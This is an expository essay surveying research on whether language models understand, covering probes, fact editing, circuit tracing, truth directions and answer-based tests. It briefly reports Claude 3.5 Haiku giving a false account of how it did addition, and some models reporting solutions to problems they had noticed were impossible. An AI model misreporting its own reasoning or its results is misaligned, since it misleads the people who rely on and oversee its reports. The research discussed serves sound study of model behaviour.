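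In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave three sizes of the model the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. With the largest model, the probes had an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. For landmarks in New York City, many of them obscure, R² was only 0.36.

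A high score doesn't require a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn one number per country and compute

$$\text{predicted latitude} = \sum_{c} (\text{average latitude of } c) \times [\text{the place is in } c]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the place is in country *c* and 0 otherwise. The probe would have learned the geography from its own training, and the model would contain only a list of countries. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. This averaged about 7% normally and 16% for places in the missing countries, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position,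 which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector per Wikipedia article and so can distinguish places that share a name.

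| Source of the vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

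Placing every place at its country's average position gives an R² of about 0.96, better than any of these results. Word associations can reveal a good deal about which country a place is in. For example, the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west are closer to American universities. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors located places on the missing continent less accurately than guessing the continent's average position.

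The Wikipedia vectors match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large. There is also some evidence that Llama-2 has finer geographical structure than a list of countries, including structure that simple word vectors don't capture. When Barenholtz removed all information about countries from Llama-2's activity, a new probe could still order places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39.

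The same comparison weakens some claims about emotions. Anthropic researchers found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity that corresponded to characters' emotions, even in stories that never named those emotions. Barenholtz tested static vectors on similar stories from a replication with 12 emotions. Averaging the vectors, which ignores word order, identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if it never uses the word "grief".

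Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack representations of places or emotions. Static vectors are a baseline for what a probe can read, but they can't explain the effects of changing a model's activity, as Chen, Gan and colleagues did with the positions of cities.

### Changing a stored fact

Some researchers have gone further and changed what a model writes about a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where a model holds a fact:

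1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activity. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activity for one token at a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

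The result is a fraction:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the restored activity contains the information needed to name Seattle. On average, early-to-middle layers had the largest effects, so Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such layer. After an edit, the model might give Rome as the Space Needle's location.

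*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability, but success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

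The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These percentages need care because there was little variation to explain, with edits achieving more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last. Surprisingly, edits worked even in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

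Hase and colleagues then made the editing task as similar to tracing as they could, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to recover the true answer. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. An effective intervention is therefore good evidence that changing one part of a model can control an answer, but much weaker evidence that the model normally produces the answer there.

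Edits also show how a model's facts can differ from a person's beliefs. Someone who learns that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark can usually name Seattle's landmark too. Meng and colleagues found that a model needed a separate edit for each direction. Even after a successful edit, the model filled in plausible new facts without evidence. The models they edited are old and small, but the test is useful for later models because a belief normally affects other beliefs.

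### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach the right answer, "Austin", in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have learned that "Austin" is likely after "Dallas" and "capital", without representing Texas.

The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the computations of parts of the model using units that people could interpret more easily. Each unit, called a feature, tended to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or capital cities. They then traced which features influenced others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, so the model seemed to use a shortcut and the two-step inference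 at the same time.

To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in features from other prompts. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento" with features for California, "Atlanta" with features for Georgia, and "Constantinople" with features for the Byzantine Empire. The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, so an association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answers, which changed because the intervention altered an intermediate step.

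This is better evidence of inference than a correct answer would be, although many texts state the facts used in both steps. The second network also only approximates the first. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples don't show how often the model works this way.

### Why text models and image models match

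If text reflects the world, a model trained on text might arrange things in roughly the same way as a model trained on photographs. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that separately trained systems do share such a structure. In one of these studies, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match ten kinds of object in an image model to ten words in a language model without any paired examples. They compared only the relations within each model, such as whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck". In the best cases, they found the one completely correct matching out of 10! = 3,628,800 possibilities. Their classifier, built on this principle, sorted photographs with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance.

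Huh, Cheung and colleagues explain the match by statistics that both kinds of data share. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two things occur together. Their pointwise mutual information measures how far this exceeds coincidence:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both in 4%. Dogs and leads then occur together eight times as often as chance would predict. If every photograph and every sentence recorded its scene completely and exactly, this ratio would be eight in both photographs and text. Models that learn these ratios would arrange their vectors in the same way, apart from a rotation. Huh and colleagues call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things.

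Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but reject the suggestion that it reveals reality at its most fundamental. People write about and draw many things they have never observed. Dragons do not exist, yet English and Portuguese texts both connect them with serpents and monsters, and so do pictures. Text and images can therefore match without either being accurate.

They also use the shared structure to answer Bender and Koller's story about the octopus on the telegraph line, by giving the octopus a camera. It arranges its images by how often things occur together, and tries different ways of lining them up with the words on the cable. Once it has identified some words, it can use the same alignment to work out roughly what a coconut looks like, although it has never seen one.

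An obvious objection to Ramidi and Scharp's story is that Bender and Koller's octopus had no camera. An octopus with a camera resembles the reader of the Linear A encyclopaedia, except that it has to find the key itself. The story still counts against the idea that patterns in signals contain nothing about what the signals mean, because the patterns could help a creature that sees to identify the right objects. An octopus with only the signals would have the patterns but nothing to compare them with.

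Ramidi and Scharp have a second answer, which doesn't require the model to have a camera. They suggest that a model's words have meaning because patterns in the world caused the patterns in people's writing. This resembles the chain of testimony that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. On this account, the words get their meaning mostly from that causal link, and the match with image models is evidence that the world shaped the text, not a source of meaning.

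The match could also have less interesting causes. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, cameras record light that human eyes can see, and similar training methods can give unrelated networks similar geometry. Ramidi and Scharp raise these problems themselves, and note that some common measures overstate how similar two networks are. However, image models trained without labels matched static word vectors better than models trained on labelled images did, which is difficult to attribute to human labels. The word vectors came from a simple program, so this finding is evidence about what text contains, not about anything special to large language models.

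### The search for a truth direction

A model's activity might contain a map of Europe and still not distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers have therefore looked for a "truth direction" along which the activity differs between true and false statements. Finding one could help people detect when a model writes something that conflicts with information it contains.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of labelled statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", which is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a Meta model of 33 billion weights. Their probes did well on subjects left out of training, so the researchers tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range across three layers.

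| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negations, with none in training | Negations, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so most of the scores in the middle column are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get roughly 18% of the negated scientific facts right, because it would misjudge every negation whose original it had judged correctly. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original versions of the same statements and on negations from the other subject, and the scores were still poor.

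Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their probe receives a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ and gives each a number between 0 and 1. Training makes this penalty as small as possible:

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe can meet both requirements by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann found a probe that did nearly this. At one layer, its average output was 0.97 for ordinary sentences and 0.04 for negations, although about half of each were true. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even after they followed Burns and colleagues' procedure for hiding which sentences contained a negation.

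Later work handled negation better. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported two relevant directions in several models. True statements differed from false ones along the first direction whether or not they contained a negation, but along the second the difference reversed for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without negation can learn a mixture of the two directions, which would explain why it fails on negated ones.

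A harder problem is that a person has to label the statements used to train a probe, and "most people believe this" or "a textbook contains this" would fit nearly all the labels as well as "this is true" does. A probe trained on astronomers' opinions in early 1860 might have learned to classify the existence of the planet Vulcan as true. Logical consistency doesn't solve the problem, since a consistent set of statements can be false.

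Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why an accurate probe might not have found a belief. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, so you make money by predicting the opposite. Your forecasts rely entirely on what he tells you, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activity into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

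In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for an internal state that represents what a model believes:

- *Accuracy*: it is generally right about matters on which the model has good information.
- *Coherence*: it respects logical relations, so that it doesn't count both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects, for chemistry as well as for companies.
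- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The 2023 probes met the first criterion on ordinary statements, failed the second on negations, and were not tested on the fourth. The criteria exclude the uncle's nephew or niece, but they don't require consciousness or a body. Anyone who thinks belief requires these will not find the criteria sufficient. Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, and so has no beliefs in the full sense. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that an investor may care only about making a profit and still need beliefs to do so. Tracking what is true might similarly help a model predict text, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

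### Contradictions that the ratings miss

A model might not use information that something is wrong when asked for a judgement, even if its activity contains that information. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, using 25 pairs of short stories, most of them written by psychologists for studies of human readers. In one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger after ten years as a strict vegetarian, while in its partner she orders the same meal but has never worried about her diet.

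They gave the stories to six models with between 7 and 72 billion weights. They trained probes on the models' activity, first at the end of the sentence about the order and then at the end of the story. Separately, they asked the models to rate how coherent each story was. The table shows how well each measure separated the coherent stories from the incoherent ones, with 50% expected by chance.

| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own coherence judgements |
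|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The average ratings for coherent and incoherent stories were often almost the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, the smaller Qwen2.5 gave the coherent stories 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The larger Llama distinguished them best, with 6.47 and 4.61. Writing out reasoning before answering, as the last two models in the table do, didn't reliably help. Qwen3 found fault with harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

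The probes had an advantage over the models, which had to find the problem themselves. The experimenters had trained the probes on labelled stories and chosen which sentence to test. A lower score at the end of a story also doesn't prove that the model had lost the information, because the model can still use activity from earlier tokens.

The probes may mostly have detected how unexpected the cheeseburger was, rather than incoherence. De Langis and colleagues tried a third version of each story. In Mary's, a friend overhears people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumes that they mean Mary. The cheeseburger is still surprising after so much talk of vegetables, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes separated these stories from the incoherent ones only 41% to 64% of the time. With about 50 stories in each comparison, even 64% is only about two standard errors above chance, and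 de Langis and colleagues reported the score from each model's best layer, which tends to raise it.

They also found that probes did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than when it clashed with a character's habits. Human reading times showed no such difference. A model can learn from many other texts that deserts are dry, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from this story. The models in the study are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores may be out of date. They still illustrate a distinction that matters for the view that science consists of stories that survive checking. A system that generates a story may contain information that would help to reject it, but that information helps only if something uses it to judge the story.

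### Three grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three grades of understanding, each of which depends on seeing a different kind of connection.

The lowest level of understanding is *conceptual*, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for "the coloured bridge in SF", for descriptions in several languages and for pictures of the bridge, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer, even when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories. But the model had also learned from images, so this is weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

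*State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks how things change. *Principled* understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, contains many facts but not the principle contained in EQUATION.

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from small networks that first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly do well on new ones. Researchers call this grokking. One such network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it represented numbers as angles and combined them using a familiar identity:

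$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

The identity holds for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network was never trained on, so it can replace a memorised table. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks often become simpler inside as they begin to generalise, as one would expect if a rule had replaced the table.

They also stress how different this is from human understanding, because a model may use several mechanisms in parallel for one task. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked it how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. This resembles human confabulation, since the explanation was fluent and plausible but did not match what had happened inside the model.

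The three grades make disagreements more precise but can't settle all of them. A critic could accept that the model has a feature for the bridge and still deny that it has the concept, perhaps because it has never crossed a bridge or can't decide to cross one. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that such structures function *analogously* to human concepts. This is important evidence if understanding consists of internal structure, but it covers only part of what understanding needs if experience is also required.

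### How much remains unexplained

Features may be less reliable than their labels suggest. Researchers often find them with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may stop working on unfamiliar text, one concept may split into several features, and a person may misread what a feature responds to. A label based on a feature's strongest examples can also miss what the feature does in weaker ones. Researchers can catch some of these mistakes through interventions, but they have to know which change to try, and the most thoroughly checked examples tend to be those where someone already had a good guess.

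These difficulties have led some researchers to change their aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a "more pragmatic vision" for interpretability that emphasizes safety-relevant tasks researchers can test on current models. Beckmann and Queloz base their argument on the field's findings but describe many of its theories as working hypotheses.

Some researchers are also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. A fluent translation can be wrong, so researchers have to test it, for example by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

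## Tests that judge understanding from answers

Most people judge a language model by its answers and never see its internal activity. Tests of answers are easy to run, and they work even on models whose developers keep the weights secret. But a model can answer correctly because somebody had already written the answer down, or incorrectly for reasons that have little to do with what it knows, and the better tests are designed to separate these cases.

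### Grape juice and gravity

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, citing prompts that it had continued absurdly. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users tried the same prompts and got sensible answers. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote new prompts. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so Summers-Stay, who had credited GPT-2 with an abstract kind of understanding, ran the prompts for them.

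In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, tries to sniff it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had assumed that grape juice was a poison. But the cold and the sniffing sound like the start of a poisoning story, and GPT-3 had learned to continue stories, so its answer may have come more from the genre than from a false belief about grape juice.

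They also warned that their totals were "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on a game that ran on GPT-3 and thrown out the ones it handled well, so the collection was bound to contain a lot of failures.

Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. One prompt was about a child born while the mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 put the birth in Barcelona on the first run and in Tokyo on the second. A tester who ran the prompt only once could have concluded either that GPT-3 understood the situation or that it did not.

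The writer Gwern Branwen's rule for such cases was that sampling can show that a model has some knowledge but can't show that it lacks it. For example, one user had GPT-3 write the part of Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. "Hawking" answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line too, in which the questioner politely corrected Hawking and said the answer was three.

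Other users looked for questions that nobody was likely to have written about. One user asked GPT-3 how long gravity would have to last before switching off for ever if a bullet fired straight up was to come back. GPT-3 answered two minutes, which is roughly right, because in that time gravity takes 9.8 × 120 = 1,176 metres per second off the bullet's speed, and a fast rifle bullet starts at about 1,200. However, the user had needed to warm GPT-3 up with unrelated physics questions first.

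Someone later gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot the same puzzle, with a starting speed of 1,500 metres per second and gravity stopping after five minutes. It correctly calculated that the bullet would be 9,000 metres up and falling when gravity stopped, but then concluded that the bullet would fall for ever. At its true speed of 1,440 metres per second, the bullet would hit the ground in about six seconds.

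Gwern's rule needs a limit, because a tester who keeps trying will eventually get a right answer by luck. On a yes-or-no question, five random guesses include at least one right answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). Van Duijn and colleagues hold that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity any more than failing one disproves it. They draw on the distinction in cognitive science between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusing. A model may fail to answer in the required format but still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

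Another tester gave GPT-3 a numbered list of instructions for continuing the text, such as avoiding lists, writing numbers as words and putting every third sentence in another language. The list itself broke many of these rules. It ended with the unfinished line "The problems began when I started to", which GPT-3 completed with a string of facts about the children's novel *Island of the Blue Dolphins*, including dates written in digits. The tester concluded that GPT-3 had treated the instructions as text to imitate. A commenter objected that the instructions contradicted one another and that no answer was clearly right. The commenter also recalled a classroom trick that most people fail, in which a sheet tells pupils to read everything before they begin and the last line tells them to write their name and do nothing else. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text at that stage, so its failure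 is weak evidence about what it could have done with training in following instructions.

The same tester proposed a better test of whether a model follows the world or only the text. Suppose someone's diary ends with a promise to go on holiday for two days if tomorrow is sunny, and to leave the diary at home. A model that only extends the diary's pattern will write another entry, while one that keeps track of the weather and the writer should expect a blank page if it predicts sun. But if earlier promises like this came just before gaps in the diary, a model could predict the gap from the text's pattern alone, and the test would no longer distinguish the two kinds of model.

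In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on six prompts that an earlier version had failed, and it got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can show improvement but not decline. They ran 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. With samples of this size, a difference of five points could easily be chance. The new version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it got wrong a sum about frogs on a log that the old one had got right. The marking was strict. When a diner had no spoon for a bowl of soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or failing that for a fork or a straw, and Davis and Marcus counted this as a failure because of the fork.

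Neither study tested people, but someone put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but five-year-olds have plenty of experience of the world, so the result casts doubt on the assumption that anyone with common sense would pass easily.

The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail short everyday questions in text. But a sensible answer to the grape juice prompt would now be little evidence of understanding, because Marcus and Davis published their prompts with notes on what was wrong with each bad answer, and later models have probably learned from that page.

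### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A model that adds 35 and 48 and gets 83 may have worked out the answer or may have seen it before. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which by changing the rules of familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 35 + 48 makes 84. You still add each column and carry, as in school arithmetic, but you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands the method should be able to use it in either base.

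They describe a task as a function that takes a problem *x* to an answer *y* under a set of rules or circumstances *w*:

$$f_w(x) = y, \qquad f_{\text{base 10}}(35 + 48) = 83, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(35 + 48) = 84$$

Most tests vary the input, *x*. Wu and colleagues instead changed the assumed conditions, *w*, to ones that text rarely assumes, in 11 tasks. They also gave each model a much easier question to check whether it had taken in the new conditions, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

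| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, score | Easy check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Placing three objects by compass direction | East and west swapped | 98% | 23% | 100% |
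| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 54% when judging whether chess openings were legal after some pieces had been swapped. Half the openings were legal, so this score is close to guessing. GPT-4 could identify where the swapped pieces stood but couldn't tell which moves the new positions allowed.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the pattern. GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60%) and base 16 (74%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer in text. In the guitar test, it did best with the altered tuning that players use most.

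A model that passes both versions probably has a general method, unless it has also practised the changed one. If it passes only the usual version, its score there made its method look more general than it was, but it may still have done more than memorise answers. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88% of the base-9 sums right, which memorised base-10 sums could hardly explain. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

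The comparison is fair only if both versions are equally hard, and sometimes they aren't. In one task, the model had to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Many musicians would recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected that people might do worse under time pressure and recover if they had time to think. *FlowBench* (2026) gives some evidence from a different kind of task, in which people and models answered questions about how a pictured scene would change after a movement. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer the same and 68.5% when it changed the answer. On questions about which object was nearer, they got 54% right when the movement changed the answer, and every mistake was the answer that had been right before the movement. GPT-6 Astra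 did better than people on both broad types of question the study compared, though people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People evidently stick to the old answer too, and doing so doesn't show that someone has no idea how objects move.

Changing the details of well-known puzzles has a similar effect. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models often repeated the reasoning for the familiar version of a logic puzzle after the experimenters made a small change to it. Collins and Thorne found the same problem with their apocalyptic version of the Monty Hall problem. Those models are now more than a year old.

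*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports more recent results. Four models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, solved all 52 standard engineering problems. The researchers then wrote 25 harder ones, in which the physics differs from one range of conditions to another. Scores ran from 0 to 25, with seven models solving at least 22. Among models with middling scores, most wrong answers were recognisable textbook shortcuts. Some models therefore still apply the usual method where it doesn't fit, but the best ones now largely avoid this on problems of this kind. The study also included problems with no possible solution, and some models noticed the flaw but reported a solution anyway.

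A changed-rule test works only if the model hasn't practised the changed rule. A developer could easily generate millions of base-9 sums, and a model trained on them might then add well in base 9 but badly in base 13. Wu and colleagues could not know how often their altered tasks had already appeared in the models' training text, so the true gap may have been larger than the one they measured. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing a new rule for each test and not publishing it beforehand.

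### Defining a concept and then using it

An examiner testing whether a student understands haiku can't ask about every haiku. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

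Their formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if nobody can answer all of them correctly and still have the wrong idea:

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

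Nothing guarantees this for a language model, because a model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ. The model could then answer every question in *S* correctly and still get other cases wrong in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but it then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When shown its attempt, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme.

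The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model got a definition right, it then had to use the concept in three ways.

| Use of the concept | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits | 0.55 | About 28% |
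| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of numbers differ in the top row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the judging task. Random guessing would get half the examples wrong, so a doubled rate of 1 means guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical reply, objected that the doubling inflated the results, and it halved all the published figures. Halving is right for the judging task, but the other two rates had not been doubled, so halving them made the models look better than they were.

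The reply's main objection is stronger. A correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this, and found that requiring several correct judgements as well as a definition improved the models' later answers only modestly. They also gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give the test to a group of people, so nobody knows whether people who define a slant rhyme well go on to make mistakes 5% of the time or 25%.

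Some failures may also have little to do with whether the model understands the concept. A model receives tokens instead of letters or sounds, which makes rhymes and syllables harder for it than for a person. Van Duijn and colleagues list this as one thing that can hide a model's competence. For the psychology questions, experts identified biases in 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments.

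*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reverses the test by giving models definitions that the researchers had falsified. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both of the models that reason before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the others rejected. One definition described a spare component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the main component. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models knew the term well enough to fill in the gap, and so missed it. A model that accepts such a definition may understand the concept but overlook the error, as people overlook a missing word in a sentence they expect. It is harder to explain this way the cases in which a model's written reasoning pointed out the problem and the model still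 accepted the definition.

Passing a define-then-apply test is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat a definition, as long as the examples are new. A failure shows that the definition alone was poor evidence of understanding. It doesn't show whether the model has the wrong idea, has several conflicting ideas or made a slip while writing. The 32 concepts and the labelled answers are public, so developers could train a model on every concept. A high score after such training would be weak evidence of how well the model understands the thousands of other concepts.

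### Whether the answers fit together

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had a wrong but consistent idea of a concept. They had models write examples of the concept, then asked the same models in a fresh conversation whether those examples fit it. The test needs no answer key, because when the two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. The answers conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o, about 31% for Claude 3.5, and less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering.

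People have long disagreed about what such contradictions show. In 2020, a forum user called skybrian argued in *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* that asking what GPT-3 believes is like asking what a library believes. Nothing is wrong with a library that holds books that contradict each other. If school textbooks and rants about a flat Earth differ in style, GPT-3 will describe a round Earth or a flat one depending on which style it is continuing.

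One reply was that people constantly contradict themselves and deny it when someone points it out, yet we still say they have beliefs. Skybrian answered that people at least notice confusion quite often, and ask questions such as "did I hear you correctly?" Jokes would not work if we never noticed absurdity.

*Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* describes an experiment that suggests GPT-3 does more than store text, as a library does. Like a novelist, GPT-3 could continue a falsehood in one context and reject it in another. When a prompt claimed that polar bears live on tropical islands and avoid snow, GPT-3 added that they enjoy "basking in the sun and eating coconuts" and gave their scientific name as *Ursus tropicalis*. But when the experimenter put the original claims in quotation marks and added "The passage above is", GPT-3 gave the word "false" a probability of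 86%.

A commenter objected that GPT-3 doesn't know what "false" means, and wrote it only because people often write it after passages like that one. The experiment doesn't settle this, partly because it didn't include a true passage for comparison. If GPT-3 also gave "false" a high probability after a true passage about polar bears, the 86% would not show that it had recognized the false one. If it reliably gave "false" after false passages and "true" after true ones, on many subjects, the commenter would be right about how it had learned to do so, but would have to explain why this doesn't count as telling true passages from false ones.

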